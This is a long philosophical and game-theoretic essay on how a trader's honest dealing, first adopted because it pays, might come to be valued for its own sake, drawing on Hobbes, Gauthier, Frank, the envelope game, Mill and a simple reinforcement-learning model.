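# How a cooperative disposition becomes a virtue valued for its own sake

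## What is it to value cooperation for its own sake?

One of the most common reasons people keep agreements, deal honestly and return good treatment is that it benefits them. Others trust them, buy from them again and help them when they are in trouble. But some people behave this way even when it leaves them worse off and nobody would find out, and they seem to care about honesty, fairness or loyalty for its own sake. Philosophers have long asked what distinguishes these people from the merely prudent, and psychologists have asked how anyone comes to be like them. A settled tendency to behave this way across partners and situations is called a cooperative disposition. One explanation is that a person can form this disposition because it is useful and, over time, come to value it for its own sake.

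A trader who sells cloth from a market stall shows customers any flaw in a bolt before she cuts it. When a supplier undercharges her, she tells him. She repays friends on the day she promised. She began to deal this way because it brought repeat business, easier credit and friends who would lend to her again. Twenty years later, a tourist who is leaving town that evening picks out a flawed length, and the trader points out the flaw, though nobody watching could tell why she does it.

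### Four conditions behind the same conduct

She may be following a calculated strategy. Perhaps other customers are in earshot, or working out when a lie is safe would take more effort than the lies are worth. If those facts changed, she would keep quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) does not count a person as honest if she deals honestly merely because it is the best policy or because she fears exposure. An honest person treats "that would be a lie" as itself a strong reason against saying something.

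Habit would produce the same scene. In psychology a habit is a response that a situation triggers and that persists when the person no longer wants its outcome. The trader's hands turn the flawed side upwards because they have done so thousands of times, and she may notice a moment later, with some annoyance, that she has lost a sale. (Older philosophical senses of "habit" are wider and take in trained choice and feeling.)

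Or she may want to deal honestly for its own sake. Such a desire can be sincere but still narrow or clumsy. She might apply it to customers but never think to apply it to her tax return. She might tell a grieving friend a truth he didn't need to hear that day.

The virtue of honesty requires more. A virtue is a stable trait of acting, feeling and judging well, and a person who has it chooses virtuous acts for their own sake, as Aristotle also required. It shapes what she notices and expects as well as what she does. A trader with the virtue of honesty prefers honest suppliers, raises her children to be honest and does not enjoy stories about clever swindles. She also needs practical wisdom, the understanding of people and of what matters that lets good intentions succeed, which a truthful child usually lacks.

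Philosophers in Aristotle's tradition also separate full virtue, in which a person does right without inner struggle, from continence, in which she does right against a contrary desire. How they judge the struggle depends on its source. If the trader returns an overpayment in a month when she cannot pay her rent, she deserves particular credit because her circumstances make the act hard. If she finds it hard because she wants other people's money, her character falls short of full virtue. Full virtue is rare on this view, and most fairly honest people have blind spots.

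These conditions can coexist. In the same transaction, the trader may act out of habit, want to protect next month's takings, and value honest dealing for its own sake. The explanation depends on whether the trader values honest dealing in this last way at all, and on how anyone could know.

### Instrumental and final value

Something has instrumental value for an agent when she values it as a means to something else, and final value when she values it for its own sake. Suppose a trader shows a customer the flaw in a product. Asked why, she might say that she wants him to come back, because his business brings in money, and money pays for food and a home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) sets out the argument that anyone who answers such questions must eventually reach something she considers good in its own right. Pleasure is the traditional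 candidate. The philosopher William Frankena's much longer list of such goods includes virtues and cooperation, so it would not be odd for the trader's answers to stop at "because it would be dishonest not to".

One thing can have both kinds of value. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*, gives the example of a cyclist who values a bicycle because it wins races and also admires it as a fine piece of engineering. For Tenen, the difference lies in the person's reasons. Someone who values a thing only for the sake of something else always protects, seeks or maintains it because she wants it to contribute to that other thing. Someone who values it for its own sake has at least some reasons for these actions that don't depend on wanting such a contribution. By this standard, the trader can welcome returning customers and still value honest dealing for its own sake, provided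 that they are not her only reason for dealing honestly.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value*, also separate final value, which is value as an end, from intrinsic value, which depends on a thing's internal properties. Many philosophers think that people who treasure a grandmother's ring because of its relation to her still treasure it for its own sake. Tucker, in *From an Axiological Standpoint*, disputes the importance of final value for the theory of value and holds that intrinsic value is the fundamental concept. Final value is the useful notion for understanding the trader's psychology, since her honesty can be an end for her even if it matters to her because of what it expresses towards her customers.

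### Signs that a means has become an end

The obvious sign that someone values cooperation for its own sake is that she continues to cooperate when she is no longer rewarded for it. If a trader stays honest after learning that customers have stopped rewarding honesty, that is strong evidence that she is not acting from calculation. It is only weak evidence that she is not acting from habit, since habits persist by definition. If she stopped being honest, that would not prove she had valued honesty only as a means, because people can value an end conditionally. A trader who becomes guarded with a known cheat may still value, for its own sake, honest dealing among people who return it.

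A person who values honesty as an end tends to be honest even in situations where nobody has ever rewarded her for it. For example, a cloth trader who starts selling by post, where customers cannot handle the cloth, might tell them unprompted that the dye will run. *Aligning to Virtues*, an essay on what character to give AI systems, draws a similar contrast between a rule-follower who avoids lies but still misleads people and someone who has internalised honesty and takes care that others understand correctly. A habit tied to selling cloth in person would not lead the trader to disclose the flaw by post, but a shrewd calculation might, if she expects postal customers to talk to one another.

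Her feelings when she lapses are another possible sign that she values cooperation for its own sake. In a bad month she passes off a flawed length as sound, and it troubles her for weeks although nobody finds out. But Tenen shows that feeling alone cannot settle the matter. A driver may slam the bonnet in anger at a car she values only as transport, and a person who enjoys a pleasure for its own sake need not grieve when it ends. Whether something is irreplaceable doesn't settle it either. In one of Tenen's cases, a woman called Candace loses a ring that came from her partner's grandmother. No other ring would do, yet she values this one only for her partner's sake.

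Finally, the trader may endorse her honesty on reflection. She remembers that it began as salesmanship, considers dropping it, and decides to keep it. That distinguishes her from someone who finds her own scruples a nuisance. But people's considered views don't always match what motivates them. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) describes Masha, who has given up the religious law of her childhood and sincerely disavows it, but still plans lunch by asking "meat or dairy?", which changes what she eats. Aronowitz argues that Masha still values parts of her former life. Conversely, Tenen describes a student who judges that an evening in the library would be best but has no desire to go. A trader could likewise sincerely praise honesty but give it no weight when dealing with customers.

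Each sign is compatible with some rival explanation, so they have to be considered together. Samuel Scheffler's account of non-instrumental valuing, which Tenen quotes, also combines several elements: a belief that the thing is good, a susceptibility to emotions about it, a sense that those emotions are merited, and a disposition to treat facts about it as reasons for action. The strongest evidence would be that the trader dealt honestly in an unfamiliar kind of deal, with time to think and no prospect of reward or discovery, and afterwards stood by what she did. Even that would show only that she values honest dealing as an end. Whether she has the virtue also depends on her judgement and the rest of her character.

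### The act, the other person and one's own character

"Valuing honesty for its own sake" can mean several things. The trader may value the act of dealing honestly. She may value her customers, and be honest because deceiving them would be a poor way to treat people she cares about. Or she may value being an honest person. In a related distinction, Aronowitz says that a meal Masha cooks for her sister could express her desire to cook it, the value she places on her sister's happiness, or her love for her sister. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom Tenen quotes, argues that it makes sense to value most states of affairs only because people, animals, communities and things matter to us.

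The difference affects what the trader does if her assistant sells a flawed length while she is away. If she cares about the customer, she wants him to know, and it hardly matters who tells him. If she cares only about her own record, she can let it pass, because she has done nothing wrong. If the truth would hurt a customer and do him no good, a trader who cares about him might tell a kind lie, but one who values honest acts would be reluctant to. An explanation of how cooperation becomes an end therefore has to specify which of these ends it explains.

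### The prisoner's dilemma

Honest dealing needs explaining because dishonesty can be more profitable. Suppose the trader and a supplier exchange sealed parcels, money for cloth, and never meet again. Each can cooperate by sending what they promised, or defect by sending less. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The payoffs below, with the trader's listed first, are the usual ones, as in the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*.

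| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trader cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Trader defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the supplier cooperates, the trader gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. She does better by defecting whatever he does, and he is in the same position, so if both follow this reasoning they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, where *T* is the temptation to defect alone, *R* is the reward for mutual cooperation, *P* is the punishment for mutual defection, and *S* is the payoff of the "sucker" who cooperates alone.

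Ordinary exchange meets the condition. If each side values its own goods at *V* and the other's at *kV*, with *k* greater than 1, a side that keeps its own goods and receives the other's has *V* + *kV*. A fair swap leaves each side with *kV*, no swap leaves each with *V*, and a side that gives up its goods and receives nothing has 0.

Repetition changes the problem because each player can reward or punish what the other did before. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times, and the players did not defect in every round. By strict reasoning, they should have. Both players would defect in the last round, so cooperating in the round before it earns nothing, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. The mathematician John Nash commented that people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves, and that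 the argument does not apply to a game with no fixed end.

Suppose that after each deal there is a probability *w* of another, and that the supplier cooperates until the trader first defects, then defects forever. If the trader always cooperates, she can expect 3/(1 − *w*) in total. If she defects at once, she can expect 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). With these payoffs, cooperation does at least as well when *w* is at least one half. In that case, a trader who cares only about money has good reason to be honest with this supplier.

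So long as the deals continue, she will behave like a trader who values honesty as an end. We can tell them apart in the single deal. Suppose the numbers in the table are money, and honest dealing is worth a further *v* on the same scale to the trader who values it as an end. If *v* exceeds 2, that trader does better by her own standards to cooperate whatever the supplier does, so for her the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. This calculation simplifies by treating an end as a quantity that she can trade against cash. It also cannot rule out that she acted from habit.

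### The explanation in four steps

The explanation has four steps, each of which must be supported separately. First, honest dealing is useful to the trader across many relationships. Learning then reinforces it, and the parts of her mind that gain from it preserve it. Finally, she comes to value it as an end.

The disposition is useful to her only if a general tendency to be honest serves her better than judging each deal on its merits, even counting the times it costs her money. Showing that honesty pays with one regular supplier is not enough. One reason to expect a general tendency to do better is that interactions vary. Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, point out that no two interactions have exactly the same payoffs, and conclude that people are unlikely to have learned or evolved a separate strategy for every possible game.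 Some general way of acting is therefore likely, but the one that pays best may not be honest.

Reinforcement here means reinforcement learning, in which actions followed by reward become more likely. A stored estimate of how much reward honesty has brought, called a cached value, can then guide the trader without fresh calculation. Customers reward particular acts, such as a disclosure or a fair price, so the account has to show that learning strengthens honest dealing in general. Another difficulty is that, in the learning models Aronowitz describes, the agent keeps revising its estimates in light of new rewards, so an estimate that rose when honesty was rewarded should fall when the rewards stop.

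The account therefore appeals to parts of the mind that preserve the disposition. A part here is a motive or process with its own aims that competes and cooperates with others in the same agent. The trader's wishes for a steady income and for company, and her dislike of keeping track of lies, might all gain from her honesty and resist its loss. *Shard Theory*, which summarises a hypothesis about learning in brains and artificial networks, contains a version of this idea. It proposes that reinforced influences on behaviour become more likely to act again in similar situations, and that some may be sophisticated enough to model as negotiating with one another. The account needs evidence that such parts exist and that they protect the disposition after the outside rewards have gone. If they protect it only while it serves their aims, it is still a means to those aims.

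The last step is therefore the hardest. Everything before it could be true of a trader who values honesty only as a lasting means to profit. The account must show that she now has reasons for honest dealing that do not depend on what it brings her, and it must explain how the earlier steps produced them. *The co-evolution of virtue and desert* (2024) offers a competing explanation. It proposes that valuing virtue separately from its usefulness is adaptive, in which case some of the valuing may come from evolution and less of it from what the trader learned at her stall. The paper also argues that such explanations debunk the intuition that virtue has intrinsic value. That argument bears on whether she is right to value honesty, while the four steps concern how she came to value it. They allow past profit to be the cause of her honesty without being any part of her reason for it.

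## Why does a settled cooperative disposition pay?

### Hobbes's Foole

Suppose a weaver gives the trader forty bolts of cloth in spring, and she promises to pay him after the autumn fair. By autumn she has sold the cloth, and he has moved too far away to make her pay. Thomas Hobbes took up cases like this in the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature* in *Leviathan* (1651). He says that justice consists in keeping valid covenants, and that covenants are valid only where a civil power can compel people to keep them. He then considers an objection from a character he calls the Foole, who says in his heart that there is no justice. The Foole reasons that everyone looks after his own preservation and contentment, and asks why anyone should keep a covenant when breaking it would benefit him more.

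Hobbes limits his answer to covenants that the other side has already performed, as the weaver has, or that some power will make the other side perform. He argues first that a person who gains by breaking such a covenant has been lucky, and luck does not make a choice reasonable. He also argues that nobody can defend himself without allies, and allies accept only people they expect to keep their covenants. Someone who thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him can stay among them only while they misjudge him, which he cannot count on.

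This is a good argument against breaking covenants openly or often. It is weaker against someone who breaks them only when he is nearly certain that nobody will find out, like the "sensible knave" David Hume described a century later. An answer to him has to show that looking out for safe exceptions in itself leaves a person worse off, even if he spots them accurately. Hobbes's point about allies suggests how it could, since allies care what sort of person he is as well as what he has done.

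### Mistakes, reputation and the effort of calculating

A trader who judges each deal on its merits will make errors, because she seldom knows how likely she is to deal with a supplier again. Suppose a new supplier will cooperate until she first defects. He may be passing through, or he may be starting a relationship in which each deal has a 0.9 chance of leading to another. At the stakes in the earlier table, if he is passing through, she gets 2 less by being honest than by cheating. If he is staying, she gets 30 in all by being honest and 14 by cheating immediately, a difference of 16. She therefore does better to be honest if the chance that he is staying exceeds 2/18, or about 11 per cent, which is the case even if seven suppliers in every eight never return.

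*Why humans might help strangers* describes the same asymmetry in mistakes about being observed. If people punish unhelpfulness heavily enough, someone who wrongly thinks she is unobserved loses more by cheating than she would by being honest in private. Selection might then favour people who usually behave as though others were watching. Observers matter because of indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. *Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment* (Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2014) says that we watch other people, talk about them and act accordingly. *Predictable and predictive emotions* connects the possibility of future dealings with the saying that you always meet twice in a lifetime.

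Calculation also takes effort. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) describes the "social heuristics hypothesis", which holds that people save effort by following rules of thumb that usually benefit them, and that they follow these rules even in laboratory games where cooperation does not. Experimenters have tried to produce this carry-over deliberately.

Following a general rule of honesty can therefore work better than calculating each time, which takes effort and can go wrong. But the best such rule may have exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues mention always cooperating as one heuristic and always cooperating outside business as another. If the trader cared only about avoiding errors and saving effort, she could adopt a simple exemption for tourists leaving town that evening.

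Suppliers and customers can also choose whom to deal with, and they choose by guessing how the trader will behave later. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* sets out a model in which people decide whether to contribute to a joint project, and observers then decide whom to trust. Patient people are more likely both to contribute and to return trust later, so a contribution is some evidence of trustworthiness. The conditions for this to work don't depend on how much the group benefits, so a contribution can earn trust even if it benefits nobody, as with some costly displays of loyalty. The trader's partners may therefore reward her for conduct that reveals trustworthiness, whether or not it helps anyone.

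### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by agreement* (1986), tried to show that a self-interested person would do best to become someone who does not always pursue her own interest. According to *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021), Gauthier starts from Hobbes's reply to the Foole.

Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser chooses, in each situation, whatever act best serves her interests given what she expects others to do. A constrained maximiser does her part in a cooperative arrangement even when she could gain by cheating, provided she expects the others to do theirs, and the arrangement is roughly fair and leaves her better off than if everyone went their own way. With people she expects to cheat, she behaves like a straightforward maximiser. Both may return good treatment through a long series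 of deals. But in a deal that everyone knows is the last, the straightforward maximiser cheats, while the constrained maximiser does her part if she expects the other side to do the same.

If everyone's disposition were visible, constrained maximisers would cooperate with one another, and straightforward maximisers would find nobody to exploit. If dispositions were invisible, constrained maximisers could not tell whom to trust. Gauthier takes people to be "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions imperfectly but more accurately than by guessing.

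To see how well others must judge, let exploiting someone pay 1 and being exploited pay 0. Mutual defection pays *u*′ and mutual cooperation pays *u*″, with *u*″ greater than *u*′. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for one of her own kind and he exploits her with probability *q*. Otherwise both defect. The expected payoffs are then:

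| | Meets a constrained maximiser (chance *r*) | Meets a straightforward maximiser (chance 1 − *r*) |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximiser | *u*′ + *p*(*u*″ − *u*′) | *u*′ − *qu*′ |
| Straightforward maximiser | *u*′ + *q*(1 − *u*′) | *u*′ |

Weighting each row by the chances of the two meetings gives a constrained maximiser *u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′, and a straightforward maximiser *u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′). The constrained maximiser does better when

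*rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) > *rq*(1 − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*qu*′.

Dividing both sides by *rq*(*u*″ − *u*′) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/[*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)].

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from mutual cooperation. It is always greater than 1, so constrained maximisers must recognise each other more often than they fall victim to cheats. The second term reflects their losses to cheats, and it grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

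If *u*′ = 1/3, *u*″ = 2/3 and *r* = 1/2, the first term is 2 and the second is 1, so *p*/*q* must exceed 3. If constrained maximisers recognise each other six times in ten and cheats exploit them one time in ten, constrained maximisers average about 0.42 and cheats about 0.37. If cheats exploit them three times in ten, cheats do better, averaging about 0.43 against 0.38. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, with *u*′ and *u*″ unchanged, *p*/*q* must exceed 11. The argument therefore works best where the disposition is already common, and it does not explain how the first few constrained maximisers could prosper.

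Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the calculation to allow for accidental exploitation but still finds the argument defective. On his analysis, the argument arguably applies only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone chooses a disposition at the same time, *r* depends on all their choices, so nobody can treat it as fixed.

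Peter Danielson, in *Artificial Morality* (1992), accepts that some constraint can be rational but denies that Gauthier's kind does best. He tested strategies as computer programs that could inspect one another before playing. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with her, including those who would cooperate whatever she did. Danielson's "reciprocal cooperator" exploits these unconditional cooperators and cooperates only with players whose cooperation depends on hers. The trader who followed this strategy would deal honestly with suppliers who inspect the cloth and cheat the tourist who trusts her. A reciprocal cooperator does better than a constrained maximiser only while there are unconditional cooperators to exploit. But even if they disappear, they can return, because in a population of constrained maximisers they do as well as everyone else.

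In *Playing Fair* (1994), the economist Ken Binmore rejects the argument because it depends on two doubtful assumptions: that people can commit themselves in advance to a disposition that will bind them when temptation comes, and that others can tell which disposition they have. Even if both were true, in his view, the players would no longer be in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but in a different game where each could make a visible commitment before acting. His objection leaves the formula intact, but it requires anyone who uses the formula to show how ordinary people could meet its assumptions.

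### Emotions as visible commitments

The economist Robert Frank offered a psychological answer in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). People who can commit themselves in advance have opportunities that others lack. The weaver will not give credit to a trader who will pay only if it suits her in the autumn. A contract can solve the problem where a court will enforce it, and Frank proposed that emotions can solve it elsewhere. If the trader would feel guilty about cheating the weaver, she has a reason not to cheat even if he can do nothing about it. But her guilt will persuade him to give her credit only if he can tell beforehand that she would feel it. Frank argued that people often can tell, because feelings show in the face, voice and bearing in ways that are hard to control.

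He did not expect cheats to disappear, because judging people takes effort. Suppose that checking a partner carefully enough to be sure of avoiding cheats reduces the trader's payoff by 0.6. An honest trader who checks is left with 2.4 of the 3 she earns from an honest partner. If she does not check, she earns 3 from honest partners and nothing from cheats, so checking is worthwhile only when fewer than 80 per cent of people are honest. Above that level, cheats do better than honest people because nobody is on guard. Below it, honest people check and deal with one another, leaving the cheats to earn 1 among themselves. The population should therefore settle at about 80 per cent honest.

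The theory requires that people can detect honest partners, and the evidence for this is mixed. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993) that people who had talked for half an hour predicted each other's choices in a prisoner's dilemma better than chance. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* reports that people could not do so from small talk. Also, if a display of honesty is difficult but not impossible to fake, the few cheats who can fake it gain a large advantage. The trader's regular suppliers have had years to judge her, so Frank's account is more plausible for them than for the tourist.

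Signals can also be reliable for reasons other than being hard to fake. *Cooperating to show that you care* argues that, in general, the signal must be worth sending for an honest signaller but not for a dishonest one. A hungry chick benefits more from food than a chick that has just eaten, so begging can be an honest sign of need. Similarly, a trader who expects to deal with the weaver for another twenty years benefits more from his trust than one who plans to sell up next month, so she can give up more to prove that she means to be honest and still come out ahead.

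### Cooperating without looking

One such proof is to cooperate without first working out how much one will have to give up. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of asking a coworker to proofread a paper. People admire a coworker who agrees at once and are suspicious of one who asks how many pages it has. The three researchers built a model, the envelope game, to find out when people benefit from not asking.

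In each round, an envelope contains the amount the trader could gain by cheating her supplier. This amount is usually low, *L*, but with probability *h*, less than one half, it is high, *H*. She chooses whether to open the envelope, then cooperates or defects. The supplier sees both choices and decides whether to end the relationship. If he continues, there is another round with probability *w*. Whenever the trader cooperates, she receives *a*, which is less than both *L* and *H*. Her cooperation benefits him, and her defection harms him so badly that he would rather not deal with someone who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

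Suppose the supplier will leave if she opens the envelope. If she never opens it and always cooperates, she can expect *a*/(1 − *w*) in total. If she opens it, the relationship is over anyway, so she may as well cheat and take whatever is inside. Not looking is therefore an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing strategy alone, when

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ (1 − *h*)*L* + *hH*.

Now suppose that he doesn't mind her looking and will leave only if she cheats. She can then wait for a high temptation and take it, so she will keep cooperating only if the relationship is worth more than the largest temptation:

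*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *H*.

Let *a* = 1, *w* = 0.9, *L* = 2, *H* = 40 and *h* = 0.1. The relationship is worth 10 to her and the average temptation is 5.8, so she does better not to look if looking would end the relationship. If she can look without penalty, she will eventually find 40 in the envelope and cheat. Not looking supports cooperation here because she weighs the relationship against the average temptation rather than the largest one.

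This explains how a general disposition can beat even accurate calculation. Someone who calculates perfectly would make the right choice about each envelope, but the supplier would not deal with her. He gains nothing directly from the envelope staying shut. But if there is even a small chance that a trader looks, he does better to pay attention to whether she does, because a trader who looks may be waiting for a large temptation.

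Hoffman and colleagues also tested whether such behaviour could emerge without anyone planning it. They simulated populations in which strategies spread in proportion to their payoffs, a rule that can describe evolution, imitation or reinforcement learning. They started the populations with random mixtures of strategies 10,000 times, for 50 values of *a*, and recorded the results after 1,000 generations. Some populations settled on cooperation without looking, some on a mixture of looking and not looking, with partners who punished only defection, and some on constant defection, which is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs. Cooperation without looking can therefore emerge and last in this model, but where a population ends up depends partly on where it starts.

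In another version of the game, if the trader looks, she also learns how likely she is to meet the other person again. People may then learn or evolve to ignore who is watching, so that others can expect them to cooperate even when nobody is. This version comes closest to explaining the trader's honesty towards the tourist. If her regular customers value a trader who doesn't ask whether a buyer will return, she may do better overall by never asking, even though she misses some sales to tourists. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) extends the idea to one-off dealings.

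### Do people trust those who do not calculate?

The explanation requires that others can tell whether someone calculated before cooperating, and that they reward her if she did not. Hoffman and colleagues cite evidence that deliberation slows reactions, raises heart rate and sometimes makes people blush or stammer. They also cite an experiment in which people read about someone returning a lost wallet and judged her more favourably if she did so without hesitation. In another, people cooperated more with those who had helped a third party while believing that nobody could repay them.

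*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports a more direct test. One player first decided whether to pay a cost to help someone else. A second player then decided how much money to entrust to the first. The experimenters tripled this money, and the first player chose how much to return, which measured her trustworthiness. In one experiment, she could check the exact cost of helping before she decided. In the other, the researchers measured how long she spent considering the cost. Some of the second players could see how she had reached her decision, while others saw only what she had decided.

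Jordan and colleagues reported that players were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they decided, which suggests that they did so to signal trustworthiness. People trusted these uncalculating helpers more, and the helpers did return more of the money entrusted to them.

Attempts to repeat these findings have had mixed results. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, retested one central result from each of 26 papers. The result from the paper by Jordan and colleagues did not replicate in a sample of 1,826, compared with 735 in the original. They note that when one result fails to replicate, the paper's other findings would not necessarily fail too.

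Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, ran five experiments with a similar design, each with 1,306 pairs of players. They again found that not checking the cost of helping signals trustworthiness, but they found only mixed evidence that observers placed more trust in helpers who had not checked. That is a serious gap for the model, in which not checking benefits the helper only because other people respond to it. The experiments used brief online encounters between strangers. A supplier who has watched the trader for years may respond more strongly, but the experiments did not test that. The signal also did not extend to people who paid to punish a cheat.

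### What the usefulness leaves unexplained

Hoffman and colleagues conclude from their model that authentic altruism is possible. People who think only about the benefit to others earn more trust, which can outweigh the sacrifices their altruism sometimes demands. But they cannot get the full benefit of that trust if the benefit is their reason for acting. A trader who ignores temptations only because doing so benefits her will want to look when she suspects that a temptation is unusually large. If she values honest dealing for its own sake, she cares less about what she gives up by being honest, so she has less reason to look and can earn more trust.

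The supplier in the envelope game, however, responds only to whether the trader looks and whether she cheats. He would treat her the same if she left envelopes shut out of habit, religious obedience or fear of her own weakness. The simulations also start with people who already have a strategy, and they show which strategies spread but not anyone's reasons for following them. Gauthier's agents choose their disposition because it benefits them, but a person cannot come to care about honesty just by deciding that caring would benefit her. (Derek Parfit's reply to Gauthier, that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it, concerns a different problem.) If the trader's concern for honesty grew out of the rewards of honesty, some process other than her own decision must have produced it.

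## How can learning turn a means into an end?

In 1731 the English clergyman John Gay proposed that experience alone could explain why people approve of virtue without thinking about what it does for them. Some of his contemporaries, including the philosopher Francis Hutcheson, attributed this approval to an inborn moral sense. Lustila (2017), in *John Gay and the Birth of Utilitarianism*, quotes Gay's account of how the approval develops. We first see, or imagine, that something promotes our happiness, and so "we annex pleasure to those things". In time, we cannot think of the thing without the pleasure.

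Gay also explained why people forget how this happened. Nobody can work out before every choice what will make her happy, so people rely on principles formed from past experience. Gay called these principles "resting places", where deliberation can stop. As Lustila notes, he thought that people rarely examine them, find them hard to root out and experience them as instincts. The trader may sincerely but wrongly believe that she has always hated lying. Gay did not think that association favours virtue in particular, and he illustrated it with envy. Association produces goodwill because we depend on other people for our happiness, and so learn to connect theirs with ours.

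The encyclopedia entry *Gay, John (1699–1745)* records that the philosopher David Hartley traced his *Observations on Man* (1749) to Gay's idea. Hartley made association the basis of a general theory of the mind.

### Mill on money and virtue

The best-known account of how a means becomes an end is in John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863). Mill holds that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, so he has to explain why people also want virtue for its own sake. He compares virtue with money. Coins, he says, are in themselves no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, and people first want them only for what they buy. But some people come to want to have money more than to spend it, and they want more of it even as their desire for the things it buys declines. Mill concludes that such a person wants money as "part of" his happiness. Having it makes him happy, and failing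 to get it makes him unhappy.

Mill thinks people can come to want virtue for its own sake, as they do money, power or fame. At first they want it only because it brings pleasure and, above all, protects them from pain. Later they may want it for itself, even on occasions when it brings none of its usual benefits. Mill approves of this change because nothing makes a person so valuable to others as a disinterested love of virtue, while the love of money, power or fame often makes him harmful to them.

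Mill's remarks on power and fame may explain why some means become ends while others remain tools. He thinks power and fame attract us mainly because they help us get nearly everything else we want, and that we desire them so strongly because we associate them with all those other things. By the same reasoning, the trader is far more likely to become attached to honest dealing, which has brought her customers, credit, friends and help in bad years, than to her shears, which do little for her besides cut cloth.

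In "Hedonism", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore called Mill's phrase "part of happiness" nonsense. Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and Moore argued that coins cannot be part of anyone's pleasure because they are not feelings. If a man wants coins for themselves, he wants something other than happiness, and Mill's claim that people ultimately want only happiness is false. Moore accused Mill of hiding this problem by treating a means to an end as if it were part of that end. He also thought Mill had confused two senses of "end", what people desire and what is desirable.

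A defender of Mill could say that the relevant part of happiness is the pleasure of having money, or of knowing that one is virtuous. Mill says that people who want virtue for its own sake want it because being aware of it pleases them, or because lacking it pains them. But if the trader is honest in order to enjoy knowing that she is honest, her honesty is a means again, and a pill that produced the same feeling would do just as well. Mill would not accept this distinction between wanting honesty and wanting the pleasure of knowing one is honest, because he regards desiring a thing and finding the idea of it pleasant as the same psychological fact. That is doubtful, since the trader may be pleased that she was honest because she wanted to be honest.

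Moore's objection damages Mill's theory of what is good more than his psychology. Moore does not deny that people come to want money for its own sake, and he uses that fact against Mill. The explanation of the trader's honesty relies on Mill only for the same fact.

Mill describes a second way a motive can outlast its origin. A person of confirmed virtue carries out her purposes without thinking of any pleasure in them, and continues even when the pleasure has faded or is outweighed by pain. He attributes this to habit, which can make us will what we no longer desire, or desire something only because we will it. He wants people to develop such habits because others need to be able to rely on them, and pleasant associations alone are too unsteady for that. But he considers this state of the will a means to good, not a good in itself. A trader who has acquired a new desire and a trader whose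 habit has outlasted her old desire would both be honest with the tourist, and Mill gives no test for telling them apart.

Two later psychologists named the general phenomenon. In 1886 Wilhelm Wundt described the heterogony of ends, in which pursuing a goal has unforeseen effects that give the person new motives. The trader discloses flaws to keep her customers, finds that they now ask her advice, and begins to care about advising them well. In 1937 Gordon Allport went further with his principle of functional autonomy, which holds that an adult's motive can be independent of the motives it grew from, so that the link between them is purely historical. One of his examples is a workman who feels he must do a job properly even though his income and other people's praise no longer depend on it. But calling a motive independent does not explain what sustains it.

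### A stored estimate is not yet an end

Reinforcement learning offers a more exact account. The trader stores a number, *Q*, which estimates how well honest dealing pays. After each honest deal she receives a reward, *r*, and corrects the estimate by a tenth of her error:

*Q* becomes *Q* + 0.1(*r* − *Q*).

If *Q* starts at 0 and each honest deal gives a reward of 1, *Q* is 0.1 after one deal, 0.19 after two, and about 0.88 after twenty.

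This is a simplified form of Q-learning, which Aronowitz sets out in full. The full version adds to each reward a discounted estimate of the value of the agent's best next action, so value spreads backwards from a result to the steps that led to it. Telling a customer about a flaw earns the trader nothing that day and may lose her the sale. But suppose it reliably produces a customer who trusts her, with whom her best dealing is worth 1. If she discounts the next step by a tenth, the stored value of telling him about the flaw rises towards 0.9. As in Gay's theory, something that had no value of its own has acquired value from what it leads to, and the trader keeps no record of where that value came from.

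If customers then stopped rewarding honesty, *r* would be 0, and twenty more honest deals would lower *Q* from 0.88 to about 0.11, though she would probably not make all twenty. If hiding flaws has a stored value of 0.3, she would stay honest for eleven unrewarded deals and then start hiding flaws. During those eleven deals she would look like someone who values honesty for its own sake, but she would be honest only because her estimate is out of date.

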